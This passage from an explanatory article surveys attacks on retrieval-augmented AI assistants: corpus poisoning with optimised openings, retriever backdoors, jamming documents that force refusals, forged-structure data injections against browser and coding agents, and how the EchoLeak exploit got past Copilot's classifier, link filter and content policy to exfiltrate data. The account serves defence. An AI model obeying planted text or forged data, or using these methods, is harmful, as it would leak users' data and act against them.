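The researchers also prove that, for some simple kinds of embedding, deciding whether any opening can reach a given score is NP-hard, so no known fast method works in every case. This gives little protection in practice, because the attacker only needs an opening that scores higher than the genuine passage in place K, not the best possible one.

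Longer openings worked much better. Averaged over all 11 collections, three tokens got the text into the top five for 28.4% of questions, five tokens for 63.0% and ten tokens for 94.1%. These are some of the individual results:

| Collection | Documents | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 26,000 | 24.0% | 78.2% | 100% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58,000 | 31.6% | 73.4% | 97.8% |
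| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 171,000 | 0.4% | 7.6% | 87.6% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 4.6 million | 45.8% | 91.4% | 100% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 5.4 million | 10.2% | 62.4% | 99.8% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 7.9% | 35.3% | 74.0% |

With a ten-token opening, the rate was above 97% on eight of the 11 collections. Lengthening the opening to around 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80% on the harder collections.

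These figures come from one open embedding model. Chang and colleagues then tried eight models on the finance collection, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud, and describe the results as near-perfect throughout. That seems slightly overstated, since the result for the OpenAI model was 80% in one of their later tests. Still, larger and newer models were no safer than small ones.

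### Why a large collection gives no protection

The table shows no link between a collection's size and its resistance to a single planted text. The retrieval condition explains this, because adding a million documents about other subjects leaves $s_K(q)$ unchanged. Only genuine documents close to the question can raise it.

Chang and colleagues call this score the corpus competition level. On NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed, the score averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The attack sometimes failed on MS MARCO because the collection held several good answers to many questions, not because it was the largest.

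For the travel assistant, this means an attacker can target some questions more easily than others. If the policy, the wiki and dozens of old tickets all explain how to file a claim, a planted text competes with many relevant documents. It has less competition on a question that the company's documents barely cover, such as the rules for an office that opened last week. The employee is also less likely to notice a wrong answer to such a question.

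Raising K, the number of passages retrieved, also makes retrieval easier for the attacker, because the planted text only has to outrank a lower-ranked passage. But the model also sees more genuine passages, which may weaken the planted text's influence.

### One email and a stolen key

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval, since retrieval alone does not complete an attack. They took one employee's mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public archive of the bankrupt energy company's emails, and had a model write ten questions that this employee might plausibly ask. One was about the process for checking deals and getting brokers to confirm them. For each question, they added one malicious email to the mailbox and asked an AI system to find and summarise the relevant emails.

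The email was meant to make the system run a script that would read an SSH key (a file that lets its owner log in to other computers) and send it out. Its text falsely stated that the IT department required the script before anyone could read the messages. In the test, the script sent a dummy key to an address on the same machine.

The researchers ran this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Each model worked either as a single agent with several tools or as a team, in which a coordinator assigned tasks to separate agents for searching, writing code and running it. The table shows how often the key left:

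| Planted text | GPT-4o, one agent | GPT-4o, team | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | GPT-4o-mini, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload placed directly in the context | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| Expected question copied in front | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Optimised opening | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| Optimised opening and question | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

The 80% figure is the paper's best-known result, and the abstract rounds it up to "over 80%". GPT-4o almost always refused to run the script when it worked alone, but usually ran it when it worked as a team of agents. The researchers suspect that dividing the work removed the warning signs. The agent that ran the code saw only a request from another agent in its team, not the email or the user's question.

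The differences between the rows are harder to interpret. In this test the email reached the top five every time, even when the attacker had just copied the question, so the gap between 56% and 80% must have arisen after retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini the order is reversed. The test used only ten questions, each repeated five times, and some results varied by around 20 percentage points between repetitions. It is good evidence that one email can be enough, but weak evidence that the optimised opening made the difference. The evidence for the optimised opening comes from the 11 collections and from another email test with GPT-4o, in which the email was retrieved 56% of the time when the attacker copied the question and 100% of the time with the optimised opening.

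GPT-4o also dates from May 2024, well over a year before the paper appeared, so the 80% doesn't show how often a current model would run the script. The retrieval results are less likely to become outdated, because they depend on the embedding model and the collection, which a more cautious language model wouldn't change.

### What the attacker has to guess

The attacker has to prepare each opening for a particular question before anyone asks it, but doesn't have to guess the exact wording. When Chang and colleagues had software reword the questions, the planted text still came up more than 90% of the time on eight of the 11 collections, but the rate fell to about 44% on TREC-COVID and 68% on MS MARCO. The agents in the email tests also reworded questions before searching, often cutting them down to a few keywords, and still almost always retrieved the optimised email.

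At 21 cents each, texts for a hundred different questions would cost an attacker about $21, but somebody is more likely to notice a hundred planted texts than one.

The attacker must also know or guess which embedding model the company uses. On the finance collection, openings made with the smallest Qwen3 model worked on only 10% of questions when the target used OpenAI's model. Openings transferred much better within the Qwen family, and those made with OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Many installations keep the default model of some popular software, which an attacker can look up, so this requirement protects a company less than it seems to.

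The position of the opening can matter too. With most of the models, an opening made for the start of a text still worked more than half the time when the researchers moved it elsewhere, but with OpenAI's, success dropped from 80% to almost nothing at position 20. Ingestion software that joins a planted text to the end of another passage could therefore spoil the attack by accident.

Chang and colleagues tested only searches that rank by embedding. Many companies use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching, and many add a reranker. Keyword matching may be only a modest obstacle. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), an attacker who knew two randomly chosen words of the question achieved 39.5% exposure in hybrid search, on 162 long questions about scientific claims. This figure measures only retrieval, not what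 a model would do with the text.

Splitting documents into passages and reranking them seem to matter more. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) notes that earlier attacks commonly assumed a system that indexes whole documents and ranks them once. Many of these attacks became much weaker when the system split documents and reranked the passages, even though their texts had done well in the first search. The same researchers then designed an attack that allows for both steps, so this protection may weaken against an attacker who knows how the system works. Filters that look for unusual text may also hinder attacks, since an optimised opening reads like gibberish.

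### Attacks on a whole topic

An attacker who wants to influence everything the assistant tells staff about one hotel chain can't predict every question they will ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) studied this case in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, where the attacker has a sample of questions about a topic and wants a text that is also retrieved for questions he hasn't seen.

The method aims at the middle of the sample. If the similarity score is a simple product of embeddings, a text's average score over the sample questions $Q$ equals its score against their average embedding:

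$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)\cdot E(t) = \Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} E(q)\Big)\cdot E(t)$$

The attacker can therefore aim at one target instead of hundreds. If he can plant ten texts, he sorts the questions into ten groups and aims one text at the centre of each. To find the wording, the program calculates how changing each token would change the score. This requires the embedding model's parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open.

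Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine embedding models on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, with questions on eight topics such as Harry Potter. They used half of the questions on each topic to create the passages they planted and the other half to test them. With ten planted passages, about one per million in the collection, six of the nine models ranked at least one in the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions.

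They then reused ten of the Harry Potter passages, unchanged, against OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can search a user's files. They added the passages to a collection of the seven novels and asked 20 new questions about Harry Potter. The software retrieved a planted passage for 65% of the questions, compared with 5% when the passages contained only the hostile message without the optimised words. The answers turned negative about Harry Potter in 35% of cases, so nearly half of the retrievals of planted passages had no visible effect.

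The nine models differed considerably in how easy they were to attack, partly because of how they measure similarity. Some use the dot product of the embeddings, so a planted text with a very long embedding can score highly for many unrelated questions. For example, if a question has the embedding (4, 3), a genuine passage with the same embedding scores 25, while a planted passage with the embedding (30, 40) scores 240. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the embeddings' lengths, would rank the genuine passage first, with a score of 1 against 0.96. Models whose embeddings all fall within a narrow range of directions also appeared easier to attack, though Ben-Tov and Sharif present this as a correlation and do not establish the cause.

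One model, Contriever, was exceptionally weak, and many earlier studies had used it. This affects how to interpret the results of *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which went beyond single topics. The researchers grouped 500 varied questions by similarity and made one planted text for each of 100 groups. Across four collections, the largest with nearly 48 million passages, the system on average retrieved a planted text for 93.2% of the questions and gave the attacker's answer to 81.2%.

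Ben-Tov and Sharif got far lower figures when they aimed 100 texts at varied questions. On most models, a planted text appeared in the top ten for only 5% to 20% of the test questions. The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Geng and colleagues used Contriever in their main experiment and tested their texts on the same 500 questions they had made them for, while Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on about 7,000 questions that their attacker had never seen. An attacker who knows little about what people will ask would probably get results closer to Ben-Tov and Sharif's.

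### Changing the question or the retriever

An attacker can change the user's question to match the planted text, instead of writing the text to match the question. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls something between the user and the system, such as a browser plug-in or a proxy server that forwards requests. He also plants five passages that begin with a question he has chosen and support a false answer to it.

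When an employee asks about reimbursements, a compromised plug-in adds an instruction to the request, telling the model to ignore the earlier text and answer the attacker's question instead. This shifts the request's embedding towards the planted passages, so the retriever finds them. The model then receives both the instruction and passages that appear to support the attacker's false answer. Because the same addition works on any request, the attacker doesn't have to guess what the employee will ask.

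Across eight language models and three collections, the attack produced the false answer in 98.125% of cases on average. In the same comparison, PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that only plants passages and requires the attacker to know the question, reached 92%. The result has a narrow basis, though, because Wang and colleagues used one fixed target question per collection and again used Contriever as the retriever. The attack failed when too few planted passages reached the context, and some models did not follow the added instruction.

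The attack also assumes considerable access. Someone who controls a proxy that rewrites requests may be able to rewrite the answers too, and then has no need to plant anything. The combination makes most sense for an attacker who can change the requests but not the answers.

Xu and colleagues describe a related attack on coding assistants, RAG-Pull, which shifts the embeddings of programmers' requests towards code the attacker has chosen.

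The third possibility is to tamper with the retriever itself. A company that downloads an embedding model from a public site trusts whoever trained it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), the attacker plants a backdoor in the retriever during training. The retriever then returns normal results for ordinary questions, but returns the attacker's passages when a question contains a certain trigger. The trigger can be a grammatical mistake, as in the example question "Who starring in the movie", so a user could set off the backdoor without any help from the attacker.

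*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies the idea to tools that look up sample code before writing a program. The attacker uploads a harmless-looking retriever to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, and a developer builds it into a product. For requests the attacker has chosen, the retriever returns insecure code that the attacker has planted in the collection. For all other requests, it has to work as well as a clean model so that routine quality checks don't reveal the backdoor.

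Both of these attacks need planted passages. In principle, a malicious supplier could do without them by training the retriever to keep returning one document that is already in the collection. For the travel assistant, this could be an outdated version of the policy. An investigator who searched the collection for planted text would find nothing, because every document would be genuine. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) examines the threat that malicious retrievers also pose to agents that run their own searches.

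A backdoored retriever also takes more work to remove than a planted document. The company has to replace the embedding model and then re-embed every stored passage, because embeddings from different models can't be compared.

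## What can planted text do without giving the model an order?

A planted passage, like the wiki page with the false filing deadline, can do harm without containing a command. Filters that search for instructions miss such a page, and training a model to ignore instructions in documents doesn't help, because the page contains no instructions.

### False answers

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* that a planted text must meet to produce a particular wrong answer. The retriever must select the text for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when the text is its only context. They released the attack as a preprint and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025.

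These conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question ranks very high in the search but gives the model no answer. The planted text therefore has two parts, like the emails that Chang and colleagues tested:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

The planted text $P$ consists of $S$, the part that gets it retrieved, and $I$, the false story. GPT-4 writes the story, in about 30 words, from the question and the attacker's answer. A program then checks whether a model given only the story produces that answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4 writes a new version. Two or three attempts were enough on average. For $S$, an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the question itself. To make a system name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, the attacker plants the question followed by a false report that Cook moved there from Apple in 2024.

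The researchers chose 100 factual questions from each of three collections and planted five texts per question. On Natural Questions, which has 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia, a system using Google's PaLM 2 model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection. The planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of other questions and changed none of the answers, so ordinary use would rarely reveal them.

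Planting only the question succeeded 3% of the time, and planting only the story 69%. A text that ordered the model to give the false answer succeeded 62% of the time, partly because the retriever selected it less often than the complete PoisonedRAG text. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that combine several facts, the retriever found both texts almost every time. The order then succeeded 93% of the time, and the complete PoisonedRAG text 99%.

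The figure of 0.0002% makes the attack look more lopsided than it was. The system passed only five passages to the model, and planted texts took about 96% of those places, so the model rarely saw a genuine passage. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts among the five:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
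| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text still succeeded about half the time against four genuine passages, but genuine passages are not always relevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant. The planted text therefore often competed with only one or two relevant passages. The system in the PoisonedRAG tests also answered only 70% of the Natural Questions correctly without any attack, so some of the attacker's successes came on questions the system would have got wrong anyway.

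### Attacks with a single passage

Planting five texts for one question takes more effort than planting one, and somebody is more likely to notice them. Five texts may also outnumber the correct passages, which matters for defences such as RobustRAG that have the model answer from each passage separately and combine the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed the attacker one text per question.

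CorruptRAG plants a text that repeats the question, says that many outdated texts give the correct answer, and adds that the latest data confirm a different one. This resembles the saleswoman's claim in the Copilot experiment that her report overrode all others. The planted text discredits competing texts without telling the model to do anything. With four OpenAI models, the attack succeeded on 85% to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 52% to 69% for PoisonedRAG when limited to one planted text.

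The researchers then added a language model originally meant to detect prompt injection. It caught 95% of the attacks that contained an explicit order, and their success rate fell to 6%. It caught only 10% of the CorruptRAG attacks, which still succeeded more than 90% of the time. In the same test, it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean cases, a higher rate than for the CorruptRAG attacks.

AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), plants text that imitates a well-sourced document. A program identifies the people, places and relations in the question, and GPT-4 writes a passage that covers all of them. It then adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. Across six models and three collections, one such passage per question succeeded in 74% to 90% of cases.

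A separate experiment measured the effect of the endorsement on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave the false answer as the share of correct documents rose:

| Share of correct documents | Plain false document | False document with endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

GPT-4o almost always rejected the plain falsehood when three quarters of the documents contradicted it, but adding an invented endorsement raised the attack's success rate to nearly half. What the model learned in training probably helped it reject the plain version. A company's internal assistant would lack that protection for facts such as the company's filing deadline, which no public model has learned.

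Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, use a longer story. Their text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes an invented discovery that overturned it, and lists institutions that have supposedly adopted the new one. They also ran the earlier attacks with one passage per question, which makes it possible to compare results for the same attack in different papers. These are the ranges on Natural Questions across the models in each paper:

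| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | *One Shot Dominance* | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 52–69% | 44–67% | 30–46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 89–97% | not tested | 47–58% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 85–95% | not tested | 73–77% |
| AuthChain | not tested | 74–81% | 80–83% |
| ToxicRAG | not tested | not tested | 86–91% |

In each paper, the researchers' own attack performed best. The template version of CorruptRAG did far worse when others ran it, possibly because they used different models, retrievers and questions. Any one of these percentages is therefore a poor guide to what the same text would do in another system.

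Lu and colleagues also used very small collections. For Natural Questions, they indexed 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so almost half of the collection was planted. With 9,139 genuine passages from MS MARCO, ToxicRAG succeeded in 61% to 63% of cases. For about a third of those questions, no planted passage reached the top five search results, so retrieval probably accounts for most of the failures.

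### Slanted answers

Some questions have no single correct answer for an attacker to replace. If an employee asks which hotel chain is best for a week in Lisbon, the assistant may have to weigh twenty reviews. An attacker could influence it without stating anything false, perhaps just by pushing the favourable reviews into the top five and the critical ones out.

*FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on controversial topics. The attacker doesn't know which retriever the system uses, but can build an imitation of it by studying how it handles a large set of questions and candidate texts. The attacker then uses the imitation to design short additions to texts. These additions change what the real system retrieves, and so change the opinion in its answers.

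*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends the attack from single questions to a whole topic, slanting the answers to many related questions. In the tests, the software rewrote each question using the earlier conversation before searching. This made the attacker's task more realistic, because he couldn't predict the final search text. The attack outperformed earlier methods on every measure, and the defences tested against it were insufficient.

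Success is harder to measure here than with a false name or date. A tester can score each answer 0 if it opposes the attacker's view, 1 if it is neutral and 2 if it supports the view, and report the average change. A shift of 0.5 could mean that half of the answers moved by one step, or that a quarter of them moved from opposition to support. A user would struggle to notice either change, because he sees one answer and doesn't know how it would have read without the attack.

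### Refusals

An attacker may also want the assistant to give no answer, for example when staff ask about complaints against a hotel. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming and the planted text a blocker document. The document stops the assistant from answering a question without overloading the server. They consider jamming stealthier than a false answer, because users can check a false answer against other sources but have nothing to check in a refusal. Assistants also refuse often enough for innocent reasons that a refusal may not look suspicious.

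The researchers tried to make the model refuse by replying that it lacks information, that an answer could be harmful, or that it can't provide misleading information. One of their methods needs no instruction in the document. The attacker must be able to question the system and edit their own document repeatedly, but doesn't need to know which models the system uses.

The document begins with the target question, followed by 50 tokens that are all exclamation marks at first. In each round, a program picks one of the 50 positions at random and tries 32 replacement tokens. It puts each version into the collection, asks the question and compares the embedding of the answer with that of the desired refusal. The version whose answer comes closest goes into the next round. One document can take up to 1,000 rounds, or about 32,000 questions. A limit on questions per user, or an index that refreshes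 only nightly, would make this very slow.

The retriever selected the blocker documents for their target questions more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions. In many settings, the gibberish in these documents worked better than an explicit order to refuse. Models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to jam, which the researchers attribute partly to those models' readiness to decline.

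In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) exploit that readiness more directly. Their attack, MutedRAG, plants a question that a safe model should refuse, such as how to build a bomb. The planted text also instructs the model to forget the earlier details and turn to the new question, because otherwise the model may answer the user from the other passages. A filter for instructions could therefore catch MutedRAG, even though the refusal comes from the model's safety training.

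The researchers excluded questions that the system already declined to answer, which were 43% of the total on HotpotQA. With one planted text for each remaining question, GPT-4 refused to answer 79% of the time on HotpotQA but only about 25% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The small LLaMA-2-7B was the most affected of the eight models, refusing 97% of the HotpotQA questions. All eight models are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

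### Forged facts about sources

Planted text can also misrepresent where it came from. If the travel assistant trusts messages from the finance department, it relies on the sender's name that the email system supplies. But that name reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the message body, where an outsider can write a false one.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, published in July, study attacks on this weak point. They divide the data that an agent reads into trusted data $D_T$, which its tools generate, and untrusted data $D_U$, which outsiders can write. Trusted data include a sender's name, the identifier of a button on a web page and the record of what a tool has done. If $I$ stands for the instructions and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, a successful attack has this effect:

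$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)\big) \approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U)\big)$$

On the left, the attacker puts his text in the untrusted part. The model responds almost as if the text were in the trusted part, as on the right. In an ordinary prompt injection, the model would instead treat the text as part of $I$.

The attack relies on delimiters, the punctuation that marks where one piece of data ends and the next begins. The body of an email can contain characters that look like the end of that email and the start of another, from a trusted colleague. An ordinary program would still read this as one email, because the email tool escapes such characters, marking them as plain text. A language model infers the structure from how the text looks, so it can mistake the forgery for a real email, even if the delimiters aren't exact. In tests with GPT-5.2, forged records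 with dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked almost as often (39% of the time) as those with escaped quotation marks (42%).

The researchers built three attacks on products already in use:

- **A false button.** A web agent reads a page as a list in which every element has a number. The attacker writes a product review containing a fake "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked to summarise the reviews tries to read more and buys the product. This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser, all of which number elements in order, so the attacker can predict the number. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers.
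- **A false author.** A programmer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in an online discussion. The attacker's comment contains what looks like a second comment, written by the maintainer and recommending a harmful command.
- **A false record.** A programmer asks the agent to review a proposed change to some software and accept it if it is safe. The description of the change contains a fake record in which a tool has already fetched the code and found something harmless. The agent reviews the fake code and accepts the real, malicious code.

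The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all three attacks, the agent keeps working on the user's task, and the order it follows is the user's own request.

Most of these products ask for approval before a risky step, but this helped little. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but didn't identify the element or give a reason. The coding agents explained their reasoning, but they had based it on the forged data, so the user read that the maintainer had recommended the command or that the code had passed review. A programmer could uncover the deception by checking the original page, but then he would be doing the work he had given to the agent.

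Choi and colleagues also measured how often models misread forged structure, using 157 cases and six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forgeries succeeded in 31% to 43% of cases in JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33% to 100% of cases in web pages. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro resisted the web forgeries best, and GPT-5.2 accepted all of them.

In a simulated office with email, files and banking, an agent running GPT-5.2 without extra defences followed 0.2% of 935 injected instructions. Data injections, which plant forged data instead of instructions, succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts. A filter trained to recognise prompt injections flagged 326 of the instructions and none of the data injections. Another defence, which checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request, flagged 14 of the 108 data injections, but gave the correct reason for only one.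 This is strong evidence that resistance to injected instructions doesn't carry over to forged data, although newer models may do better than GPT-5.2.

The attacker must know the format in which the agent receives data. He can often learn it by running the agent on his own computer. The researchers extracted hidden formats by jailbreaking the models. The Hacker News reported in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, that the researchers knew of no fix, and that nobody had publicly reported criminals using it.

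### How realistic are the tests?

Researchers disagree about how well the question-answering results carry over to real systems. One objection is that the attacker has to know the target question in advance. Shafran and colleagues reply that companies often use standard questionnaires or fixed wordings. The exact wording also seems to matter little. When software reworded the questions, AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six percentage points on each of the six models.

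Earlier conversation matters more. In another AuthChain test, with GPT-3.5, adding three rounds of related conversation before the target question reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the conversation supported the correct answer. Most tests ask a single question with no conversation history, so they may overstate the danger to people who chat at length, but they closely match the situation of an employee who asks one quick question.

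Correct sources also compete with the planted ones. When Zou and colleagues gave the model 50 passages instead of five, PoisonedRAG's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%, but the attack still worked that often with only about a tenth of the passages planted. In the CorruptRAG paper's tests, that attack was about as successful with 30 retrieved passages as with five. Retrieving more passages doesn't necessarily add competition, because lower-ranked ones are often irrelevant.

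The attacker may also have rivals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, study this with a benchmark called PoisonArena. Suppose three hotel chains each plant a page claiming that their chain is the only one the company approves. At most one claim can win in any answer, so their average success rate can't exceed a third, even if each page would win every time on its own. Tests with a single attacker can't show this effect. It matters most for commercial questions on the public web, where many companies have a reason to interfere. A question about one company's filing deadline is unlikely to attract a second attacker.

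## How do planted instructions lead to data theft and unwanted actions?

Unlike the author of a false wiki page, an attacker who wants a company's data has to get information back from the assistant. He never sees its answers, so he needs it to find the data and then put it somewhere he can read.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together make data theft possible. The system has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content that an attacker could have written, and it can send that data outside the system.

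The travel assistant meets all three conditions. It can look up colleagues' claims, including destinations and bank details. It reads the travel mailbox, which accepts messages from strangers. Its chat window loads images from the web, which is enough to send data out. Suppose the hotel brochure contains instructions for the assistant to collect last month's claims and send them to the brochure's author.

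If the company removes the assistant's access to claims and lets it search only the travel policy, the brochure's instruction still reaches the assistant, but it has no claims to send. If the company stops indexing the mailbox, the assistant can still read the claims but never sees the brochure. The company could also keep both the claims access and the mailbox index, and make the chat window display only plain text, without images or links. The assistant might then obey the brochure and print the claims in its answer, but only the employee who asked would see them.

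Each condition is harder to remove than this suggests. An assistant without access to claims can still read the conversation, where an employee may have mentioned a medical trip. Untrusted text can come from the wiki as well as the mailbox, since any colleague can edit the wiki. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even offer the user a link can be used to send data out.

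Users can also create the combination by connecting tools from different suppliers to one agent. Sometimes a single tool is enough. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The server could read private code and public discussions, where an attacker can post, and it could publish proposed changes that the attacker could then read.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. Instructions planted in a brochure can make the assistant cancel someone's claim even if it has no access to confidential data and no way to send information out.

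Willison lists 14 earlier products or features in which researchers had found such a route for stealing data, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which the data left. This stops that particular theft, but the model remains just as likely to follow planted instructions in the next document it reads.

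### How an image can carry data out

A web address can contain data as well as the name of a page. When someone uses a search engine, for example, the browser often puts the search terms at the end of the address, and the server receives them with the request. An attacker can put stolen data in the same part of an address.

Many chat windows display Markdown, a simple notation that turns plain text into headings, links and images. The planted text instructs the model to write an image in this notation, with an address that begins with the attacker's server and ends with, say, a colleague's bank details. The chat window then requests the picture from that server. The picture doesn't have to exist, because the server records the whole address in its log, where the attacker can read the bank details.

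A link works the same way but normally requires a click. An employee may well click it, since it appears in an answer from the company's own assistant. Some messaging programs fetch a linked page automatically to show a preview, which removes the need for a click.

A rule that blocks any address the model has put together itself would not stop ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that ZombieAgent gave the model a finished address for each letter and digit and one for the space. The model then sent the data one character at a time by requesting the matching addresses. With these 37 addresses, an attacker could receive a 22-character account number in 22 requests.

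### EchoLeak, stage by stage

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security privately reported a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant attacked in the ConfusedPilot study. They called it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. According to Fortune (2025), the team had spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked.

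Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published material without repeating it. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker is an outsider who can't log in to Copilot but can email an employee. The employee only has to use Copilot for ordinary work, and Copilot can read whatever the employee can read.

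The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft trained to detect instructions aimed at the assistant. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and it never mentioned AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, because requests to colleagues are normal in business correspondence. He adds that classifiers have few good collections of real injections to learn from.

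Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers made the email very long and repeated the instructions under headings on many workplace topics. If the software split the email into passages, each passage would lie close to a different group of likely questions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". It is cruder than the optimised openings that Chang and colleagues later developed, but it requires no knowledge of the embedding model.

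The team also considered a subtler method, swapping or adding characters in a text, which can change its embedding considerably while a language model can probably still understand it. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered version fell as low as 0.7. An attacker could therefore spread many versions of one instruction across different topics. The researchers couldn't plan this because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, but the simple headings were enough in their demonstration.

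Nothing then separated the stranger's email from the company's files in the context. Reddy and Gujral classify this as a violation of the principle of least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires.

The model then followed the email's instruction to find the most sensitive information in the context and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. It is another case of the confused deputy, since the sender couldn't open the files but Copilot could. Copilot normally names its sources, which might have alerted the employee, but the sender had also asked the reader not to mention the email, and Copilot complied.

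Two further protections should have stopped the data from leaving. The first was a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual one of Markdown's several notations for links. The attack worked if the employee clicked a link written in another notation. The filter also missed images written in other notations, and the browser loads images without a click.

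The second protection was a Content Security Policy, which lists the addresses from which a page may load images. The attacker's server wasn't on Microsoft's list, so the browser refused to contact it. The researchers then looked for a permitted service that would make the request for them. They first found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service didn't require this. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server with the stolen data still in the address.

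Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers had been affected.

Ravia distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks, which usually required the user to point the assistant at a malicious document, or else limited what the attacker could steal. EchoLeak could take anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, while the employee asked an ordinary question. Reddy and Gujral are less convincing when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing actual data theft in a product. This broader claim is too strong, because the attack was a researchers' demonstration, and Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

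The protections failed for different reasons, which affects how long a fix can last. The incomplete link filter and the overly permissive Teams service were ordinary software flaws that programmers could correct. The classifier is harder to fix permanently because it had to sort English sentences by meaning, and an attacker can always write new ones.

### ReLeak, eighteen months later

On 3 December 2026, the same research team published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. The team had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the malicious prompts.

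All three attacks start with an email that the employee doesn't need to open, and Microsoft's injection filter stopped none of them. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes Cato's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one presented as a routine business requirement. Copilot then sent the information out without first getting the employee's permission.

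The attacks differ in how the data leaves:

| Way out | What happens | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Image fetching by Bing (CVE-2026-124115) | Copilot puts the data into an image address, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, passes the request to the attacker's server | 15 November 2026 |
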